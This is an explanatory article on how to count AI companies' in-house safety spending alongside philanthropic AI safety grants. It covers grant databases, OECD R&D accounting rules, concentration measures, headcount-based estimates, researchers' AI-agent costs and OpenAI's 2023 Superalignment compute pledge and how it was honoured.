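# Counting AI companies' own safety spending alongside philanthropic funding

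## What AI safety funding totals count, and how company spending could be added

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Its best-known technical problem is alignment, which means designing AI systems that follow their users' intentions and behave in desirable ways. Researchers study it by running experiments on AI models, writing papers and testing new systems. This work requires salaries, offices and computing power ("compute"). Some researchers work at universities and nonprofit institutes, many of which depend on grants. Others work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

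Three of those companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have well-known safety teams and pay for their safety research out of sales and investors' money. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Most published totals of AI safety funding add up philanthropic funding, which is money that foundations, funds and individuals give to others who do safety work. They rarely include in-house safety spending, which is what a company spends on safety work done by its own staff on its own computers. This omission affects estimates of the field's size and bears on the common worry that the field depends on a handful of donors.

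### The philanthropic funders and their grant lists

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders, traces it to a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

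The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides the money, and panels of evaluators recommend where it should go. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommended grants. Each entry gives the source of the money, the organisation, the amount, the charity that will receive it and the purpose. The entry for the AI Futures Project, for example, lists $2,035,000 for general support.

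Most totals rest on grant databases like this one because anyone can download the entries, pick out the ones on AI and add them up. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, built its chart of global funding this way and warns that the chart is probably too low because it omits spending by industry labs. The post estimates the companies' contribution separately, from headcount. The bulletin's table covers eleven funders, and its 2025 column adds up to about $554 million, a little of it counted twice because some funds give to one another. The table has a row for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but that row covers grants, and no row covers research inside a company.

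A grant passes from one legal entity to another, and usually at least one of them publishes it. When Anthropic pays its own staff to study how its models work, the money goes through payroll, so there is no recipient organisation, award date or statement of purpose for a grant database to record. Company accounts, where they exist, would normally include the cost in a general line such as research and development.

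Grant lists are also an imprecise record, even of philanthropic funding. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, while the funder's own figure is $351 million. The bulletin counted all public grants from two funds, which probably don't cover exactly the same grants as the portfolio Coefficient Giving describes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, and a small grant to a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters. The bulletin's 2026 estimate for the same fund is $30 million, the midpoint of a planned $20–40 million. But the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* sets aside $14–28 million for the main round and $6–12 million for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Those ranges add up to $20–40 million, so the $30 million appears to include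 money for causes that mostly have little to do with AI.

Totals based on commitments can also be much higher than what researchers spend in the same year, because some grants cover several years. Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, was meant to last five years, but the overview post counts all of it in 2021. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

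### Who pays and who does the work

Government statisticians have long had rules for this kind of problem. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard guide, separates the source of funds (who pays for research) from the performer (who carries it out).

Research and development (R&D) is *intramural* if the reporting body does it itself and *extramural* if someone else does it. Funds are *internal* if they originate within the body's control and *external* if they come from outside. These two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations. The examples below involve Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants and gets part of its money from Coefficient Giving.

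| | Intramural (the body does the work) | Extramural (others do the work) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal funds | Anthropic pays its own staff to do safety research | Coefficient Giving makes a grant to Redwood Research |
| External funds | Redwood Research carries out research with that grant | The Long-Term Future Fund passes on money from Coefficient Giving |

The Redwood grant appears in the table once from the funder's side and once from the performer's, so adding up all four cells would count it twice. The OECD's national totals therefore include only the intramural column, and performers report where their money came from. The OECD strongly recommends collecting the data from performers because they know whether the money was spent on research, how much of it they used and in which year.

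AI safety totals, by contrast, start from the funders and count what they gave away, so they include the extramural column but omit the top-left cell. This would matter little in a field where grants funded all research, but for business research in general it would leave out most of the spending. *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, from NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science and engineering, reports that companies' own money paid for $635 billion of that $722 billion in 2023, or 88%. Counting only money from outside the performing company would have given a total of $86 billion. NCSES also estimates that businesses funded $592 billion of the $792 billion that the United States spent on all R&D in 2024, in 2017 dollars. Nobody publishes the equivalent split for AI safety, and there is no reason to assume that it is the same.

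Some of the manual's conventions matter especially for AI companies. Money that a company raises from investors or borrows from banks counts as internal funds, so if Anthropic pays a researcher with venture capital, the source of funds is Anthropic, not the investor. A gift made explicitly for research is external, even when the recipient has wide freedom in how to use it. Payments between members of one business group also count as external, so a statistician who treated Google DeepMind as a separate body would record Alphabet's money as external funding. It is simpler to treat Alphabet as a single body that both funds and performs its own research, as the other two companies do.

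Eurostat's *R & D expenditure by source of funds* (2022), a glossary entry from the European Union's statistical office, identifies R&D funds partly by a direct transfer of resources. In-house work involves no transfer to another body, so whether to call it "funding" is open to debate, but that question is separate from how much the work costs.

### What in-house spending consists of

The cost has three parts:

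**in-house safety spending = staff cost + safety compute + other costs**

The OECD's definition of labour costs includes salaries, bonuses, stock options, pension contributions and payroll taxes. Stock options could be a large item at a fast-growing AI company. The definition covers only people who contribute directly to the research, and only the part of their time that they spend on it. The OECD warns in its manual against assuming that everyone in a research unit does research all day. Similarly, an engineer who spends two days a week on safety and three on making a model more capable should not be counted as working on safety full-time.

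The cost of safety compute is the number of chip-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) that safety work uses, multiplied by a price per chip-hour. Other costs include office space, software, equipment and a proportionate share of support staff.

The manual divides costs slightly differently, into labour costs, other current costs and capital costs. Compute would fall under both of the last two, since rented chips are a current cost and purchased chips are a capital cost. The manual records capital costs in full in the year of purchase, with no depreciation afterwards. If a company bought chips in 2025 and ran safety experiments on them until 2029, official R&D statistics would show the entire purchase in 2025 and nothing for the chips in later years. A price per chip-hour spreads the cost over the period of use, which makes more sense if the aim is to compare one year's safety work with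 one year's grants.

Outsiders can observe some of these terms much more easily than others, and staff cost is the easiest. Researchers put their names on papers and describe their jobs on public profiles, and job advertisements often give salary ranges, so an analyst can roughly estimate headcount and wages. Deciding who counts as safety staff is harder.

AI companies mostly don't disclose how much compute they use. Outsiders have to estimate even a company's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) labels its figures for the leading developers as more tentative than Epoch's standard data work. Calculating safety compute also requires the share used for safety, which outsiders can learn only if the company discloses it. A disclosed percentage is of little use without the total it applies to. "Ten per cent of compute" could refer to everything the company runs,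 to its research and development alone, or to the chips it had secured by a certain date.

Other costs are hidden too, and analysts usually estimate them by analogy. For example, the overview post used nonprofits' tax returns to find the ratio of total expenses to wages. This works tolerably well, but a nonprofit's total expenses already include any compute it paid for. Anyone who scales up salaries by this ratio and then adds a separate figure for compute will count some of the compute twice.

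### Three prices for an hour of compute

Even if a company published exactly how many chip-hours it used for safety, the cost in dollars would depend on the price chosen per chip-hour, and there are at least three reasonable choices.

There are three ways to price an hour of a company's chip time. The first is the company's own cost, which is the chip's purchase price spread over its working life plus electricity, cooling and the building, or the rental bill if the company rents. The second is the market rental price an outside customer would pay a cloud provider for the same hour. The third is the revenue the company gave up by not using the chip to serve paying customers.

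A hypothetical company's safety team uses one million chip-hours in a year, and its staff and other safety costs come to $6 million.

| Price used | Per chip-hour | Safety compute | Total safety spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own cost | $1.20 | $1.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Market rental price | $2.50 | $2.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Revenue forgone | $6.00 | $6 million | $12 million |

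The team did the same work on the same machines in every row, but compute makes up a sixth of the first total and half of the last. A larger compute budget would widen the gap between the totals.

Own cost is closest to ordinary accounting and to the OECD's main rule, which values R&D purchases at the price the purchaser actually paid. The market price suits a comparison with nonprofits, which would have to rent their chips. It also has a precedent in the OECD's manual, where the OECD suggests that statisticians may enter a market value for a building that a research institute occupies rent-free.

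Revenue forgone measures what the company gives up, and is the least robust of the three. It applies only if customers would have bought the extra hours. If the chips would otherwise have been idle overnight, the forgone revenue is zero, and any extra expenses of serving customers have to be subtracted. National accounts include a loosely related opportunity cost in the cost of using capital, but it is the cost of having money tied up in an asset, not of lost sales.

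### Measuring dependence on a few sources

Two measures describe how concentrated funding is. The top-three share is the fraction of all funding that comes from the three largest sources. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squared shares of all sources:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first source's share of the total, s₂ the second's, and so on. Squaring the shares gives large sources extra weight. The index is 1 when a single source pays for everything and approaches 0 when very many sources pay about equally.

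Suppose three funders give $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the index is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If they gave equal amounts, the index would be 0.33. The top-three share does not reflect this difference, because with only three funders it is 100% in both cases. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same value, about 2.2 for an index of 0.46.

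The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives an example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. Squaring the percentages and adding them gives 2,600, on a scale that runs to 10,000. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.26 on the scale from zero to one, which ProMarket (2024) describes as a valid but less common form. The top three firms have a combined share of 80 per cent.

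Both measures depend on which funders one counts as a single source. If the $30 million funder and the $10 million funder spend the same person's money, their combined share is 0.4 and the index rises from 0.46 to 0.52. Merging two funders always raises the index by twice the product of their shares, here 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The index for philanthropic AI safety funding can change depending on whether money is counted by grantmaker or by donor. Some of the money in Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that began in 2026, comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose fortunes also fund grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million in 2025, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures. Counting that money by donor instead of by grantmaker divides it among several sources and lowers the index.

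## Estimating company safety budgets from headcount

The oldest way to estimate what companies spend on safety is to use headcount. An analyst estimates how many people at each company work on safety, multiplies that number by a cost per person, and adds up the results. The quality of the estimate depends on the sources for the headcount and the cost per person.

### The 2017 tally

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based ways of doing good, made early estimates in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). They covered technical safety research at companies, universities and nonprofits.

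| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research at universities | $0 | $0 | $1.22m | $1.48m |
| Technical research at companies | $0 | $0.70m | $1.60m | $2.10m |
| Technical research at nonprofits | $0.95m | $1.65m | $1.84m | $2.08m |
| All AI safety work, including strategy and outreach | $1.75m | $3.28m | $6.56m | $9.09m |

The companies were Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, then a separate Google laboratory. The author talked to some of their researchers, and to others elsewhere, to estimate how much time each person spent on safety. The author then assumed that a full-time researcher cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute.

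It defined safety narrowly, counting only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) from machine superintelligence and leaving out mainstream computer science on related topics such as software verification. It also tried to count money in the year people did the work, which makes its figures easier to compare with a payroll than totals based on grant announcements.

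The tally's author put Google DeepMind's safety group at three to four full-time researchers at the end of 2016, based on anecdotes about hiring, and OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5. At $300,000 each, the $1.6 million for 2016 would pay for a little over five people. That roughly matches the teams' size in December, but most of DeepMind's group had just arrived, so the companies probably spent less than that over the year. Adding or removing one researcher would change the 2016 figure by almost a fifth. The author called the industry estimates very rough and the 2017 column a very loose guess.

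Several key researchers had recently moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from two nonprofit or academic groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Companies pay more, so these moves raised the field's spending, perhaps without raising its output by much. In the tally's example, a researcher leaves a lightly funded nonprofit post for OpenAI, and the cost of employing them rises about tenfold. According to a footnote, the same person might also be ten times as valuable at DeepMind.

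A tenfold increase is an extreme case. MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million and seven research fellows, or $250,000 per fellow, not far below the $300,000 assumed for industry. But in every later estimate of this kind, the total goes up when someone changes employer, even if their work stays the same.

### McAleese's replacement-cost estimate

In 2023 Stephen McAleese made a similar calculation for larger teams in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The post has newer grant data, but its company figures describe the 2023 teams and are now out of date.

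McAleese asked what it would cost to fund the companies' safety teams if they were nonprofits like MIRI or Redwood Research. This replacement cost makes company teams comparable with grant-funded organisations.

The calculation starts from gross salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pension contributions typically add about 30%, and then there are offices, travel, events and compute. To estimate all of this together, McAleese used the ratio of total expenses to wages in two nonprofits' tax returns, which was 1.6 at MIRI and 3.3 at Redwood. McAleese settled on a rule of thumb of about two:

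**replacement cost = size of safety team × median gross salary × 2**

The four companies were DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a startup founded in 2022. As a simple check, the last column below shows the midpoint of each team-size range multiplied by the full cost per employee.

| Company | Safety team (guess) | Median gross salary | Full cost per employee | McAleese's range | Midpoint × full cost |
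| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15m | $5.0m |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20m | $7.5m |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32m | $15.0m |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5m | $3.0m |
| Total | 25–95 | | | $19–54m | $30.5m |

McAleese's own central figure of $32 million a year came from Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that repeatedly draws random values from a range for each input and shows the spread of the results. The range for DeepMind goes up to $15 million, but 20 people at $400,000 each would cost only $8 million, so the model evidently varied the cost per employee too.

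The range for the total, $19 million to $54 million, is narrower than the sum of the four companies' ranges, about $12 million to $73 million. Random draws narrow the range because four independent guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. But these guesses were not very independent. One person made them all using the same idea of what a safety team is, and if that idea was too strict, it was probably too strict for all four companies. The real uncertainty was therefore wider than the published range.

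Company spending had grown to about fifteen times the $2.1 million forecast for 2017. A higher cost per person accounts for less than a factor of two of this growth, and the rest comes from more staff. At $300,000 each, $2.1 million would pay for seven researchers, while the midpoints of McAleese's team size estimates add up to 60.

Team size also has the largest effect on the range. With costs per employee fixed, moving all four teams from the bottom of their size ranges to the top raises the total from $12.5 million to $48.5 million. Half of that increase comes from Anthropic, where McAleese guessed that 10 to 40 of the 164 employees on LinkedIn worked on safety, or 6% to 24%. The expense ratio matters less overall but strongly affects how high the total could go. The midpoint teams would earn about $16.6 million in gross salaries. Multiplying that by MIRI's ratio gives $27 million, while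 Redwood's gives $55 million, slightly more than the top of McAleese's range.

Redwood is probably the better comparison for a company safety team because it runs experiments on AI models. MIRI needed few chips because its research agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. McAleese's rule of thumb is closer to MIRI's ratio than to Redwood's.

McAleese expected the estimate to be too low because a company such as OpenAI probably spends much more on compute than a nonprofit like Redwood. The formula leaves very little room for compute. If a multiplier of two covers salary plus 30% for taxes and benefits, 70% of salary is left to pay for everything else, or about $203,000 a year for an OpenAI employee on $290,000. Even if all of that went to compute, it would rent about nine chips running around the clock, at an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour.

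The estimate also combines company salaries with nonprofit overheads. Estimating the cost of an equivalent nonprofit team would require nonprofit salaries, which are usually lower, while estimating what OpenAI spends would require OpenAI's overheads. Gross salary also normally excludes stock, so $32 million was probably well below what the four companies spent on these teams. It was a reasonable first guess at the cost of hiring the same people at the same salaries into an organisation run like a nonprofit.

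As a check on the result, McAleese pointed out that both companies and nonprofits had made important contributions to the field. OpenAI, for example, had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and Anthropic had done significant work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This shows that the company teams were productive, but it is weak evidence of what they cost, because a team with a small budget can also have a very good idea.

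### Later headcounts

In September 2025 McAleese counted the field again, this time in people only. The count found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. (A full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.)

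McAleese found organisations using Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, then estimated their staff from their websites. For large companies, McAleese looked at research agendas and publications and counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. This gave 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta.

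One commenter on the count was surprised at how small the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were. McAleese agreed that they could be too low, since both companies had grown quickly and many employees might work on safety some of the time without belonging to a safety team. Another commenter pointed out that the count measured how many people work at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it would miss a university researcher who works on the same problems under another name.

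A commenter from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge objected to counting Google DeepMind but not other leading companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The commenter could see a case only for including all of them or none. McAleese promised to add more companies to the non-technical list. That list has ten people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but nobody at Anthropic, and xAI is on neither list.

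I think this objection matters for money as much as for people.

An analyst can measure the part of the field that grants could pay for by leaving out all companies, or the whole field by including every company. A spending total that includes only some companies measures neither, and it can grow simply because the analyst adds another company to the list.

Journalists have produced a much larger number. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at the leading companies and concluded that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest entry about the column, reports roughly 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and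 xAI's at two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

These numbers are second-hand, and Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that the column doesn't define "safety role". The term could cover alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, content moderators and policy staff. The two counts for OpenAI are 15 people in September 2025 and about 200 in March 2026. Hiring is unlikely to explain so large a difference, which probably comes mostly from which roles each analyst counted.

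The 3.4% figure also needs care because its denominator includes everyone who works at the companies. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the companies' open positions in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up only 12% and 7%. Job postings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs, and one posting can lead to ten hires or none. Still, they suggest that both workforces are growing fastest outside research.

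Hiring can lower the share of a company's staff who work on safety even as the safety team grows. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 100 of them in safety, and then hires 2,000 more, 60 of them in safety. The safety team grows by 60%, but its share of staff falls from 5% to 4%. The share also depends on the denominator. If a fifth of a company's employees did research and all its safety staff were among them, a safety team that made up 3.4% of the workforce would make up 17% of the researchers. The number of safety staff is more useful than either percentage for estimating a budget.

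The companies could settle the question by publishing their own numbers, and one nonprofit has asked for them. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It sent the companies a questionnaire asking for the name, purpose and approximate number of full-time technical staff of each team that mainly does technical safety research. It asked them to count each person only once and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research.

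Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a staff number, which was "10+". Its team works on product safety, such as blocking attempts to get around a model's restrictions, so even this figure falls outside a narrow definition of safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams and added "and more", and Meta named its teams, but none of them gave staff numbers. Google DeepMind has no published answer to the staffing question, although it responded to other parts of the survey. The index has no separate indicator for safety staffing or spending, so a company loses no marks specifically for leaving the number out.

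Team names also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's answer named Johannes Heidecke as the head of Safety Systems, one of the two groups that led its safety research. The institute published the index in July 2026. That same month, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president. Two years earlier, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff working on artificial general intelligence safety had left.

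A merger like this makes safety staff harder to count. When a company has a separate safety department, an outsider can try to count the people in it. Once safety researchers work in the same groups as everyone else, the outsider has to estimate what fraction of each person's time goes to safety. The estimates in the 2017 tally came from talking to the researchers, which was practical when there were about five of them.

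### The formula with newer team sizes

McAleese's formula still illustrates how much the answer depends on headcount. The calculation below uses the 2025 and 2026 team sizes with McAleese's 2023 costs per employee, which were $600,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic and $400,000 at Google DeepMind. It leaves out Conjecture, Meta and xAI. Pay has probably risen since 2023, so the dollar figures are likely too low.

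| Headcount | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McAleese, September 2025 (85 people) | 15 people, $9m | 40 people, $24m | 30 people, $12m | $45m |
| Olson, March 2026, with Mentat's figure for OpenAI (about 370 people) | 200 people, $120m | 170 people at the two companies together, $68–102m | (included with Anthropic) | $188–222m |

The second row is a range because it is unknown how the 170 people are split between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The lower figure is based on Google DeepMind's cost per person for all 170, and the higher figure on Anthropic's.

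The second total is four to five times the first, and most of the gap comes from OpenAI. Better salary data would not change that ratio, because doubling the estimated cost per person would double both totals, to $90 million and roughly $380–440 million. An analyst who wants to narrow the range should therefore start with the definition of safety staff.

Neither row is a good estimate of in-house safety spending. The first probably misses many people who do relevant work, and the second may include many whose jobs have little to do with severe risks. Both also use the nonprofit multiplier, so they include hardly any spending on compute.

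### AI use and the cost of a researcher

Headcount estimates assume that a researcher costs a fairly stable multiple of their salary. This was plausible when most of the cost was salary, benefits and an office, but it is much less so now that researchers hand a large part of their work to AI agents, systems that write code and run experiments with little supervision.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) put the median OpenAI researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, the same amount McAleese assumed in 2023 for the full cost of an OpenAI employee, including salary, benefits, office space and other overhead.

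The $600,000 figure is easy to misread because it is an annual rate based on one period, and use has been growing very quickly. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, found that recent monthly doubling by valuing use at API prices, which are what outside developers pay for access to the models.

If use had doubled every month for a year and ended at $2,400 a day, the bill for the year would be only about $100,000 per researcher, with three quarters of it falling in the last two months. If growth was slower in the earlier months, the bill was higher, though still below $600,000. The daily figure is therefore a better guide to what a researcher will cost in 2027 than to what one cost in 2026.

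OpenAI also presumably runs its own models for less than the list price. If its cost were, hypothetically, a quarter of that price, the annual rate would be $150,000.

List prices are about right for estimating a replacement cost, though a nonprofit might get a discount and might well choose to buy less. People tend to use more of something when they aren't paying for it, and researchers inside OpenAI don't pay for their agents out of a grant.

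The $2,400 figure describes OpenAI's researchers in general, and safety researchers may use agents more or less than their colleagues do. It is also a median, while a budget depends on the mean, which could be much higher if a few researchers run very large numbers of agents.

The table shows how different levels of AI use would change the illustration for OpenAI. It adds the cost of AI use to McAleese's $600,000 per employee, which already includes a little compute, so some compute is counted twice.

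| AI use per person per year | 15 safety staff | 200 safety staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | $9m | $120m |
| $100,000 | $10.5m | $140m |
| $600,000 | $18m | $240m |

For now, disagreement over who counts as safety staff changes the estimate by a factor of 13, while AI use at most doubles it. The table covers only the agents themselves. Training runs and other experiments on the company's chips would presumably add to the total, and their cost depends much more on the experiment than on how many people designed it.

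Agents also make headcount a less reliable measure of how much work a team does. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A safety team of 15 people with many capable agents may do more research than a team of 30 did two years earlier, but headcount would show a decline.

Headcount therefore helps estimate only pay and overheads, while AI use and compute for experiments need separate estimates. Two more doublings in AI use would bring it to $2.4 million per researcher per year at list prices, whereas McAleese's estimate totals $600,000 per researcher. An analyst who knew the exact size and pay of OpenAI's safety team could then account for only about a fifth of its cost, even before counting any experiments.

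## OpenAI's pledged and measured computing for safety

OpenAI has published two percentages about safety compute, but they are percentages of different totals, and neither is the share of its compute that goes to safety. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of its compute to research on controlling very capable AI. In August 2026 it estimated that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the compute used for certain work.

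### The wording of the 2023 pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI gave the team four years and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

The total therefore includes only the compute that OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023. The pledge period ends in July 2027. The compute is for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

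The "secured" compute in OpenAI's pledge could mean only chips already running or also chips under contract for later delivery, and OpenAI gave no total for either. It didn't explain whether the effort would get a fifth of that compute each year or a fifth of one year's supply spread over four years. It also didn't say who would allocate the compute or offer a way to check that it kept the pledge. The Superalignment team's own share was uncertain too, because OpenAI called Superalignment its main research bet but expected "many teams" to contribute.

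Discussion of the pledge soon omitted the cut-off date. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases.

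### How Epoch AI estimates a developer's compute

Putting a number on the pledge requires knowing how much compute OpenAI had. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.

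Epoch assigns a 90% chance that the gigawatts measure the power drawn by the computing equipment and a 10% chance that they measure the power of the whole site, including cooling. In the second case, the equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch then assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for installation. It divides the power assigned to each type of chip by the power one chip needs to get the number of chips, then weights them by speed and adds them up.

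Epoch's own inputs allow a rough check. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and is as fast as 2.53 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and about 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch's median for the end of 2025, 1.74 million, falls between these two figures.

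Epoch also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its spending on cloud compute, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At rental prices, that spending corresponds to 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, very close to the estimate based on power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, with 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power. The power-based estimates probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including those chips could raise the estimates by up to about a quarter.

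The evidence for other developers is weaker. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. For Google DeepMind, Epoch has to estimate how much of Google's compute goes to the laboratory and how much to cloud customers, advertising and other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these results for the end of 2025:

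| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |

All three totals include the compute that serves customers as well as research.

### A fixed pledge and a growing stock

Epoch has no estimate for July 2023, but its figure for the end of that year, 103,000 H100-equivalents, can serve as a proxy for the compute OpenAI had secured by July. It is probably more than OpenAI was running then and may be less than it had under contract. Using this figure, the pledged fifth would be 20,600 H100-equivalents.

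The table compares that fixed amount with OpenAI's growing stock of computing. The last column assumes that the stock quadruples again in 2026, roughly what Epoch AI expected in May.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (assumed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's compute, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | about 7,000,000 |
| 20,600 as a share (20% in every year) | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
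| 5,150 as a share (5% in every year) | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

OpenAI could have met the literal terms of its pledge while using about 1% of its compute for safety by the end of 2025. The share is higher when measured in power, since a fifth of 0.2 gigawatts is 0.04 gigawatts, or 2.1% of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025. The two percentages differ because newer chips do more computing per watt.

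The pledge was still worth a lot of money. Epoch puts one-year H100 rentals at about $3 an hour in 2023 and in the low $2s in 2024, and a large customer on a long contract presumably pays less. At $2 an hour, running 20,600 chips all year costs about $360 million, or $1.4 billion over four years. If OpenAI meant 5% a year, the cost was $90 million a year, or $360 million in total. Even $90 million is more than half of Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024.

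### What the Superalignment team received

The Superalignment team's compute budget never came close to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between these reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

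One source told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike had said much the same under his own name when he resigned that month, writing that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, but another said it had been there from the start. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn.

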